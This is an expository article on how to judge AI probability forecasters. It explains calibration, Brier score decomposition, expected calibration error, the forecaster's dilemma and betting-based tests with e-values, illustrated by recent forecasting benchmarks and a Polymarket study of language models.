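# Calibration and unexploitability as standards for trusting AI forecasters

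## Probability forecasts by AI and what trusting them requires

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of an event whose outcome is not yet known. Weather services publish such forecasts for rain, cardiologists use them for heart attacks, and betting odds on football matches imply them. AI systems now produce them for elections, wars, illnesses, prices and nearly any other question that will eventually have a clear answer. People can use two standards to decide whether to act on these forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number it gives. It is unexploitable if nobody can make money by betting against it. The two standards are nearly equivalent under some conditions, but a forecaster can also meet either one and fail the other.

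The phrase "AI forecaster" covers two different kinds of system. A trained risk model is a statistical program fitted to records of past cases, such as hospital patients and whether each of them came back within a month. Given a new patient's record, it returns a probability, and it answers this one kind of question thousands of times. A language-model forecaster takes almost any question. It combines a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, search tools and instructions about when to split up the work.

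In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it is that the rate of colds in the United States will fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had given parts of the job to three further runs of the model and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question. Their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since all three could draw on much the same public information and could share the same mistake.

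### Why one forecast proves so little

Suppose an AI forecasts a 7% probability that colds will halve by 2040. If they do halve, the forecast may still have been right, since events with a probability of 7% happen about one time in fourteen. If they don't, the outcome is consistent with 7%, but also with 1% or 30%. More generally, write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Either value of y is compatible with p unless p is exactly 0 or 1. A one-off event may not even have a true probability for p to match.

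A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the forecast was p. For example, it should happen in 70% of the cases forecast at 0.7. The match is rarely exact, because chance affects the count. On 100 unrelated questions where the true probability is 0.7, the event will usually happen between 61 and 79 times. On 1,000 such questions, the usual range is roughly 670 to 730, which is proportionally much narrower. Checking calibration therefore requires many cases. A hospital risk model accumulates enough in weeks, but a forecaster of wars or pandemics may not do so in decades.

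Pooling questions can hide errors, though. For example, an AI might give a probability of 0.7 on each of 1,000 questions. For the 500 type A questions, the event happens 90% of the time, and for the 500 type B questions, it happens 50% of the time. That makes 450 events among the A questions and 250 among the B questions, or 700 in all, so the AI is calibrated overall. But its forecasts are 0.2 too low for someone who asks only type A questions and 0.2 too high for someone who asks only type B questions. The tests in later sections give different results for this forecaster.

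Types A and B matter here only if somebody can tell them apart in time. An identifiable subset is a set of cases that a tester can pick out before the outcomes are known, using information the tester has. The timing matters because, after the fact, anyone can collect the questions on which the event happened and object that the AI should have said 1 on all of them, and only a perfect forecaster could meet that objection. The tester's information matters too. Every tester can find a difference between A and B that shows in the wording of the question, but if the difference shows only in a patient's blood test, a tester without the result sees 1,000 similar questions and no fault in the forecaster.

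### Betting against a forecaster

The second standard replaces the tester who counts with a tester who bets. Imagine a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The forecaster names the price, p, and must trade at it. A bettor is a tester who buys the contract when p looks too low and sells it when p looks too high. At a price of 0.7 a buyer gains 0.3 if the event happens and loses 0.7 if it does not. If the event happens in a fraction q of such cases, the buyer's average profit per contract is

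q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p,

and the seller's is p − q. The bettor's average gain is exactly the size of the forecaster's error on the cases the bettor chose. No real money need change hands. The bets are a way of keeping accounts, although for systems that trade on prediction markets the accounts are real, and their founders report large profits.

A forecaster is exploitable if some bettor, within given limits on information, stakes, costs and time, can profit by betting against it. Without such limits, nearly every forecaster is exploitable, including very good ones.

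To test whether a forecaster can be exploited, a tester must first specify what the bettor knows, such as the question's text or everything public on the day of the forecast. A bettor who has already seen an election result can profit from anyone who still gives a probability of 0.7, but this shows nothing about the quality of that forecast.

Stakes need a limit because a bettor with unlimited credit can profit even from perfect forecasts. If the forecaster correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip of a fair coin, a bettor can stake 1 unit, double the stake after every loss and stop at the first win, which recovers all the losses and leaves 1 unit of profit. A win comes eventually with probability 1, but after ten losses in a row the bettor is down 1,023 units and must stake another 1,024 to come out 1 ahead. A profit therefore counts against the forecaster only if the bettor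 could have earned it with a fixed budget.

Trading fees can make a small error unprofitable to exploit, as when a forecast is off by 0.01 and each trade costs 0.02. A long wait can do the same for much larger errors. Suppose the earlier 7% forecast for halving colds by 2040 should have been 5%. A bettor who sells the contract at 0.07 has to set aside the other 0.93 in case the event happens, and earns 0.02 on average. That is a total return of about 2% over fourteen years, less than a savings account would pay. No sensible bettor would bother to correct the forecast, even though it overstates the chance by two-fifths. A claim that a forecaster is "unexploitable" can therefore be checked only if it specifies by whom and on what terms.

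### AI forecasters in late 2026

There has been a lot of news about how good AI forecasts are, which is a separate question from which standard to hold them to. As Alexander points out, a success rate is useless on its own because it depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can score 100% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The main tests therefore compare AI systems with people.

Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts, runs a series of tournaments called *FutureEval*. Developers enter automated forecasters ("bots"), and professional forecasters hand-picked by Metaculus answer a subset of the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots in the summer round. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question,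 on a scale where 0 means that both teams did equally well. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally skilled teams would show a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten by chance.

The gap between the bots and the professionals has narrowed quickly. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, 17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and 20.03 that spring. By spring 2026 they trailed by only 1.25, and the gap's further shrinkage over the summer is too small to distinguish from noise. A gap that the data cannot distinguish from zero may still not be zero. The result also depends on which bots are included. When Wilson pooled all 274 instead of the best ten, the team trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and professionals took the top four places in a ranking of individuals. The near-tie was achieved by combining the forecasts of a select group of bots,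 so a ministry or hospital that buys a single off-the-shelf product can't assume it will perform as well.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, provides similar evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current material, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but their p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 were closer to indicating a significant difference.

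The scale derives from the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that an infallible oracle scores 100 and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, an ordinary human forecaster 62.8 and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that all failed to happen. The best AI systems therefore roughly match the best humans, but both fall well short of certainty, partly because of their own limits and partly because the future is hard to predict.

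The comparison also depends on an adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another objection is to the kind of questions ForecastBench uses. A program generates its "dataset questions" from time series such as share prices, while its "market questions" come from prediction platforms and are meant to require more judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites two of the market questions, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and notes that sports databases and climate records settle them. Good Judgment's clients, by contrast, ask about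 novel geopolitical scenarios and problems with sparse data. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection seems right, at least about what the benchmark measures.

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. No AI had won it before, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the contest was still running. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but still compares such tournament places to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. That comparison is about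 right, because winning a single season depends partly on skill and partly on which events happened to occur.

All three results are averages over fairly ordinary questions. Someone relying on a forecast has a type A question or a type B question, often without knowing which, and the average doesn't show how forecast quality differs between them. Some real questions may be type B. De Neufville mentions that AI agents cannot always read web pages that humans can read, so questions whose best evidence is on such pages might form an identifiable subset with worse forecasts. A better-documented case is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a given party wins the election. These are the questions that bear on policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly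 worse on them than on plain questions. The experts consulted for that essay thought the systems had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters.

Forecasts about AI itself may be another such subset. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That miss alone proves little, since one in twenty of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 5% will happen. Alexander's complaint is about a run of misses in the same direction, though some experts dispute that there is anything to explain. If the run is as steady as Alexander describes, a bettor could have profited by always backing faster progress, knowing only each question's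 topic.

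## Brier scores and calibration error

The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts was from what happened, so lower is better. For one forecast p with outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score is (p − y)². The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

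A forecaster who wants a low score should report what it believes. If it believes that the event has probability q and reports p, it expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call such a score proper. Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance |p − y|, a forecaster who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1, so it would do best by exaggerating.

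### Calibration and refinement

The same algebra splits the score of a finished set of forecasts into two parts. Take all the cases with forecast p, and let a be the fraction of them in which the event happened. With a in place of q, the average score for these cases is (p − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all cases gives

Brier = K + R,

where K is the average of (p − a)² and R is the average of a(1 − a). K is the calibration part, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. R is the refinement part, which is low when the event nearly always or nearly never happens among cases with the same forecast. It is also the Brier score that would remain if someone went back and replaced every forecast p with the matching a.

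Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the split with two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day. The other says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, so K is 0 for both, but R is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Suppose a third forecaster says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because it rains on every 75% day, but its K is only 0.0625 and its R is 0, so its Brier score is a quarter of the constant forecaster's. A user who notices the pattern can also easily correct its forecasts by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

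Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. They describe a forecaster as sorting days into bins and assigning each bin a probability of rain. K measures how far these probabilities are from the actual frequencies of rain, and R measures how mixed wet and dry days are within the bins. Anyone with the record can correct the probabilities, and Foster and Hart call one way of doing this while the forecasts are still coming in "calibeating". Separating wet days from dry ones requires knowledge of the weather. For example, if rain usually lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who has noticed this can separate the days after a first wet day, when the chance of rain is 90%, from the days after a second, when it is 10%. Each of those bins contributes 0.09 to R, compared with 0.25 for a bin that is half wet and half dry.

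### Faults hidden in the refinement part

The AI that answers 0.7 to all 1,000 questions has a milder form of the constant rain forecaster's problem. The event happens 700 times, so K is 0 and the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, all of it refinement. If the AI had answered 0.9 to the 500 type A questions and 0.5 to the 500 type B questions, it would also have been calibrated, but its score would have been (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. The difference of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, which is how far 0.7 is from both 0.9 and 0.5.

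A tester who sees only the forecasts and outcomes cannot find this error, because K would also be about 0 and the Brier score about 0.21 if all 1,000 questions had a true 70% chance. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) therefore split refinement into two parts. "Grouping loss" comes from differences between cases that get the same forecast, and "irreducible loss" is what would remain even with the best possible forecasts from the same information. In the example, grouping loss is 0.04 and irreducible loss is 0.17. The paper points out that a Brier score of 0.15 could belong to a forecaster that no one can improve on or to a poor one. It also describes a calibrated cancer test that gives a 60% risk to every patient in a group, although everyone in one part of the group has cancer and only 20% of the rest do.

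A tester can measure part of the grouping loss by taking cases with the same forecast, dividing them by a known feature and comparing how often the event happened in each group. Dividing the 1,000 questions by type gives 90% and 50%, which reveals the full grouping loss of 0.04. Dividing them by the day of the week they were asked would give about 70% in every group and reveal none of it. The method can therefore show that a forecaster has lumped different cases together, but it can't rule this out. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied it to ready-made image and language classifiers and found grouping loss, notably on data unlike their training data.

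### Expected calibration error

Machine learning papers often report expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between p and a, without the squaring. The constant rain forecaster has an ECE of 0, so ECE alone is not a good basis for choosing between forecasters.

It is also surprisingly hard to measure. If a forecaster uses only a few values, such as 10%, 20% and so on, the tester can count outcomes at each value. But a hospital risk model may output 0.6137 once and never again, and a single outcome says almost nothing about whether 0.6137 was right. Testers usually get round this by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often 15 of equal width, and pooling the forecasts in each:

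binned ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average forecast in the bin − event frequency in the bin|.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of forecasts at 0.62 and at 0.68, and the event happens in 68% of the 0.62 cases and 62% of the 0.68 cases. Both groups of forecasts are off by 0.06, but the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.65, so the bin's measured calibration error is 0.

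Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few cases, so chance shifts the observed frequencies and inflates the measured error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each measured on 200 cases with 15 bins. The measured error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a formula for a simple case, in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly between 0 and 1. The squared version of the binned error then averages about b/(6n), where b is the number of bins and n the number of cases. For 15 bins and 200 cases that is 0.0125, the same as if every forecast were off by 11 percentage points. With 20,000 cases it falls to the equivalent of about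 1 point. A published ECE is therefore almost impossible to interpret without its sample size and number of bins.

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) calculates how many bins a tester can use in an example with 5,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity, where the errors go through 50 cycles of too high and too low across the scale. A test with few bins misses these errors because they cancel out within each bin. The tester can use at most 303 bins if the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss are to add up to no more than 10%. But the calculation assumes the size of the errors, which a real tester does not know.

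Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that when forecasts can take any value in some range, no method can estimate ECE accurately for every possible pattern of errors, however many cases there are, because the errors might alternate too finely for the data to show. Their own method avoids bins by sorting the cases by forecast, multiplying each case's error (y − p) by the next case's error and averaging the products. If forecasts in some region are too low, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, so the products are positive on average. If the forecasts are calibrated, the products average out to about zero. On average the method never overstates the squared ECE, and it understates it badly only if the errors swing sharply between neighbouring forecasts. Assuming they don't seems reasonable for most trained risk models.

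Language models also complicate binning because they favour round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 mostly used numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 to state its confidence in its answers to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Changing from 10 bins to 20 moved the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. With so few distinct numbers, a tester could drop the bins and count the correct answers at each number instead.

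### What calibration guarantees to a user

The best reason to care about calibration, even though a forecaster can achieve it by saying 50% every day, is that it helps the people who use forecasts. Suppose that in each of the 1,000 questions above, the event would cost a user 1, and the user can insure against it for 0.6. Insurance is worth buying when the probability is above 0.6, and the AI says 0.7 each time, so the user always buys and pays 0.6 per question. Never buying would have cost 0.7 per question on average. No other rule based on the forecasts alone would have done better, so the user has no regret.

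Regret here means the amount a user could have gained, on average, by switching to the rule for turning forecasts into actions that turned out best in hindsight. If the AI had said 0.5 on all 1,000 questions, the user would not have bought insurance and would have lost 0.7 per question, for a regret of 0.1.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general version. Every decision problem defines a scoring rule, which is the loss from acting on forecast p when the outcome is y. The rule is proper because acting on the true probability gives the best expected result. The score under any proper rule splits into calibration and refinement parts, and the calibration part equals the user's regret. Foster and Hart show that under any bounded rule this part is at most M√K, where K is the calibration part of the Brier score and M reflects how much is at stake. As K goes to 0, regret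 goes to 0 for every user with bounded stakes. The converse also holds, so a forecaster that leaves none of these users with regret must be calibrated.

There is a strong argument for calibration as a minimum standard because calibrated forecasts are useful to people facing different decisions. A weather service doesn't need to know whether its readers are planning picnics or closing harbours. But the way the Brier score ranks forecasters may not suit every user. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse under a different proper scoring rule. Users facing different decisions can therefore reasonably prefer different forecasters, even when both are calibrated.

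The square root makes the guarantee loose, since a K of 0.01 still allows a regret of a tenth of M. The guarantee also covers only bounded losses. This excludes the logarithmic score, another common proper rule, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 for an event that happens. Finally, it measures regret only against other ways of using the same forecasts. Someone who follows the constant rain forecaster has no regret by this measure, but would do much better by following the alternating one.

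The most serious limit is that the user must act on the forecasts alone. Suppose the insurance buyer can tell type A questions from type B. On type A the event happens 90% of the time, so insurance at 0.6 is worth buying. On type B it happens 50% of the time, so going without costs only 0.5 on average. Insuring type A alone costs an average of 0.55 per question, against 0.60 for someone who takes the AI's 0.7 at face value. The forecasts are still calibrated, but trusting them costs this user an extra 0.05 per question. Foster and Hart show that calibration is not enough for users with such extra information. The forecasts would have to be calibrated within every combination of forecast and type, which is the idea behind multicalibration.

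Many users know something the forecaster has not used. A doctor who reads a risk score, for example, has also seen the patient. The no-regret guarantee therefore fits an automated system that acts on the number alone better than an expert who treats it as one piece of evidence.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only on the cases that ended in disaster is misleading because, unlike the type A questions, those cases can't be identified in advance. Suppose a flood has a 5% chance in each of 1,000 cases and happens in 50 of them. An honest forecaster says 5% every time, and an alarmist says 90%. Over all the cases, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.0475 and the alarmist's is 0.77. But if an inquiry examines only the 50 floods, the honest forecaster scores 0.90 and the alarmist scores 0.01, because y is always 1 in those cases and so the best forecast is always 1.

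*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and collected examples from public life. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press treated economists who had predicted it as unusually skilled. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

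To measure the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes of a random quantity. An ideal forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. The ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. This reversal disappeared when the simulated quantity was highly predictable, so the dilemma is worst for the hard-to-predict events that people most want forecasts of.

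Testers can still give extra weight to disasters, as long as they also score the other cases. For example, they can score every case on questions such as "will the river rise above this height?" for a range of dangerous heights, so that false alarms count as well as misses. The extremist came last again under a score of this kind.

The choice of which cases to score can change which forecaster looks better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to come out best on scores that counted only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that covered every case. The AI models forecast too few extremes and lost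 points mostly for misses, while the physics-based model forecast more extremes and lost points mostly for false alarms.

Scoring only the observed records is clearly the worse method, but the weighted scores are not conclusive about the AI models. Biegert and colleagues point out that one of these scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, while an emergency planner might well want the reverse. The differences between the models also came mainly from miscalibration rather than from how well their forecasts separated extreme from ordinary weather, so recalibration might remove much of the difference.

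A similar problem affects tests of language models on past questions. Suppose a tester in 2025 collects questions asked in 2024 and keeps only those that already have an answer. A question about whether an event will happen by 2030 can be in that set only if the event has already happened, so a model can answer "yes" without forecasting anything. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

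### A test on 3,000 Polymarket questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses the Brier score and its parts to test language models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The study drew 3,000 markets across nine subject areas from more than 600,000 resolved yes-or-no markets. About half had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Six models gave a probability for each question based only on its text, without web search or the market price.

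The benchmark was a constant forecast equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes in each half. Like the constant rain forecaster, it is calibrated but uses no information about individual questions. On the later questions it scored about 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is better by 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5 32B, a smaller open model, scored 0.210, not significantly different from the benchmark, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, significantly worse. The Claude models' lead is small, even allowing for the benchmark's slight advantage of using the exact share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody knows in advance.

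Li and colleagues also report the parts of Claude Opus's score. On the later questions, calibration error contributed 0.012 of the total 0.193, so perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only to about 0.181. Nearly all of the loss was in refinement. Some of that must be real unpredictability, and some must come from facts the model could have found with a search engine, but the study doesn't show how much comes from each. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices or with expert forecasters, either of which would have given some idea of what score was achievable.

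Scores varied more between subjects than between the Claude models. The table shows Brier scores on the later questions, leaving out entertainment and finance, which had only 14 questions each.

| Subject | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.143 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
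| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.192 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Sport | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.225 |

The table doesn't show which subjects to trust AI on, because Brier scores also depend on the mix of questions. If almost every answer in a subject is "no", a forecaster can get a low Brier score by giving every question a low probability, and the table has no separate benchmark for each subject. The weather scores might reflect skill, or just a set of questions that mostly have the same answer. Geopolitics has only 34 questions, and the scores of two versions of Opus differ by more than a factor of two, so those figures are best ignored.

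Newer models did no better than older ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, a small but statistically significant difference, and Sonnet 4.6 was indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.5. This is more striking because the newer models had an unintended advantage. Li and colleagues meant the later questions to fall after every model's training data ended, but according to their table, Sonnet 4.6's data runs to January 2026. Roughly two in five of the later questions it answered had resolved before then, so it could have seen some of the answers.

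The Claude models also tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation of squared errors between pairs of them was 0.53 across the earlier questions and 0.75 across the later ones, so adding a second Claude model's forecast would have helped little. All six models worked without search tools, so their scores are a poor guide to the performance of systems like those from FutureSearch or Cassi AI, which look for current evidence before they answer.

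## Testing a forecaster by betting against it

A betting test runs while forecasts are still coming in, whereas Brier scores and calibration checks are calculated from a finished record. If the bettor wins a lot, that is evidence that the forecasts are wrong. The French mathematician Jean Ville formalized the idea in 1939. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, describes Ville's condition that a strategy risking only a fixed amount of money should not go on winning forever, even if the bettor keeps changing the stakes and switching sides.

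### The rules of the game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, set out the game for yes-or-no events. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, and each round has four steps:

1. The forecaster and the bettor see the available information about the next question.
2. The forecaster states p.
3. The bettor chooses a stake s, the number of contracts it buys. A negative s means that it sells.
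4. The outcome y arrives, and the bettor gains s(y − p), which may be a loss.

The bettor remembers every earlier round and sees p before choosing s. It can make any bet that it could pay for if the bet lost. At a price of 0.7, a bettor with 1 unit can buy up to 1.43 contracts, because each could lose 0.7, or sell up to 3.33, because each could lose 0.3.

*Four Facets of Forecast Felicity* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) shows that the bettor would gain nothing from being allowed to trade more than one kind of contract. Suppose a bet pays the bettor a if the event happens and b if it doesn't, where a negative payment is a loss. The forecaster considers the bet fair if pa + (1 − p)b = 0. Any such bet is the same as buying a − b contracts at price p. For example, at p = 0.7, it is fair to win 3 if the event happens and lose 7 if it doesn't, and this is the same as buying 10 contracts. A bet that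 the forecaster expects the bettor to lose money on is always worse for the bettor than some fair bet. A bet that the forecaster expects the bettor to make money on is against the rules, because winning it would not show that the forecaster had made a mistake.

### Why a rich bettor is evidence

Suppose the forecasts are right, meaning that each event has probability p given everything the bettor knows. Every bet then breaks even on average, so the bettor's average wealth stays at 1 however it varies its stakes. Now suppose the bettor stops as soon as it has 20 units. Its average wealth is still at most 1 and its wealth never falls below 0, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. By the same argument, if the forecasts are right, the chance that the bettor ever multiplies its money by c is at most 1/c, which is known as Ville's inequality.

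The ban on debt prevents a gambler from succeeding simply by doubling the stake after every loss. With a first stake of 1 unit and a budget of 1,023, the gambler can pay for ten coin flips. The gambler almost always wins 1 unit, which multiplies the money by only about 1.001, but loses everything about one time in a thousand.

The words "given everything the bettor knows" mean that the same forecast can be right for one bettor and wrong for another. The AI that answers 0.7 to all 1,000 questions is right for a bettor who can't tell type A from type B, but wrong for one who can. Shafer also points out that a betting test depends on what happens, whereas coherence concerns bets that win whatever happens.

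### Calibration as a bettor's profit

Derr and Williamson connect this game to calibration with one line of algebra. Take any group of n cases. Its calibration gap is the distance between the average forecast and the average outcome. Multiplying the gap by n gives

n × gap = |Σ (y − p)|,

where the sum runs over the group. But Σ (y − p) is also what a bettor gains by buying one contract on every member of the group. If the sum is negative, a bettor who sold one contract on each would have gained the same amount. The forecaster is therefore calibrated on the group exactly when neither of these bettors makes money.

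The stake can depend on anything except the outcome. A bettor testing one group stakes 1 on its members and 0 on everyone else, so each identifiable subset has its own bettor. Ordinary calibration needs one bettor for each forecast value, for example one who bets only when the forecast is 0.7. Multicalibration needs many more, because it also divides the cases by group.

Calibration and unexploitability therefore apply the same condition to different bettors. In an ordinary calibration check, the bettors know only the forecast and keep the same stake until the record ends. To be unexploitable, a forecaster must also withstand bettors who use other information, change sides when a pattern changes, or quit while they are ahead.

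A calibration check has the benefit of hindsight, unlike a real bettor. It ignores the sign of Σ (y − p), so the tester can wait until the end to see whether buying or selling would have made a profit, while a bettor has to choose in advance. Some profit on paper is therefore normal. If an AI correctly gave a probability of 0.7 to each of 500 unrelated questions, chance alone would leave either the buyer or the seller with a profit of about 8 on average.

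### Betting on the 1,000 questions

In the 1,000-question example, the profits are much larger. A bettor who buys a contract on each type A question pays 350 in total and collects 450. If the bettor also sells a contract on each type B question, they collect 350 and pay out 250. The total profit is 200, or 0.2 per contract. A bettor who buys a contract on every question breaks even, paying 700 and collecting 700.

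The same error costs the AI only 0.04 in Brier score. The two numbers differ because comparing Brier scores is like betting at a worse price. If a rival forecasts r instead of p, its advantage on one question is

(y − p)² − (y − r)² = 2(r − p) × (y − (p + r)/2).

This is the profit from buying 2(r − p) contracts at a price halfway between the two forecasts. A rival that forecasts 0.9 on type A questions buys 0.4 of a contract at 0.8. Each full contract gains 0.1 on average at that price, so the rival gains 0.04. Derr and Williamson use bets of this kind to show that calibration tests and comparisons with rivals can detect the same errors. If the rival's forecast is very close to p, so is the halfway price, and a bettor can scale up the tiny stake.

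The contrast looks even greater for small errors. An error of 0.05 in a forecast raises the Brier score by only 0.0025 on average, which is easy to overlook next to a typical score of about 0.2. A bettor who exploits the same error gains an average of 0.05 per contract, which becomes a large sum over thousands of contracts.

How quickly the bettor's winnings become convincing evidence depends on how it bets. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use Kelly betting, which makes the money grow as fast as possible in the long run. If the forecast is p and the bettor believes the true probability is q, the best stake multiplies its money by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't.

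On a type A question, a bettor who knows the true rate puts two-thirds of its money into contracts. It then multiplies its money by 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 nine times out of ten, and by 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 the rest of the time. The average growth in the logarithm of its money is

0.9 × ln(1.29) + 0.1 × ln(0.33) = 0.116,

or about 12% per question. Since ln(20) is 3.00, the bettor needs about 3.00/0.116 = 26 questions to multiply its money by 20. On type B questions the growth is slower, and it needs about 34. Individual runs would vary around these figures. The table gives the same calculation for a smaller error.

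| True rate when the AI says 0.7 | Cost in Brier score | Profit per contract | Questions to multiply money by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (type A) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.5 (type B) | 0.04 | 0.2 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 490 |

An error a quarter as large takes nearly twenty times as many questions to detect. Profit per contract makes small errors look more important than the Brier score does, but betting still requires a long record to detect them, because an average gain of 0.05 is much smaller than the swings of single contracts.

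If the questions come in random order, a bettor who can't tell the types apart gains nothing on average. As far as it knows, each question has a 70% chance, so its best stake is zero. If all the type A questions came first, the bettor would see about 90 events in the first 100 questions and could start buying, even without knowing that there were two types. The AI would still be calibrated over the full 1,000 questions, but it would lose money to this bettor.

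### E-values and stopping early

Statisticians call the factor by which such a bettor has multiplied its money an e-value. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2020) formally defines it as the observed value of a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that the forecasts are right. One divided by an e-value is always a valid, though usually cautious, p-value, so an e-value of 20 is at least as strong evidence against the forecasts as a p-value of 0.05.

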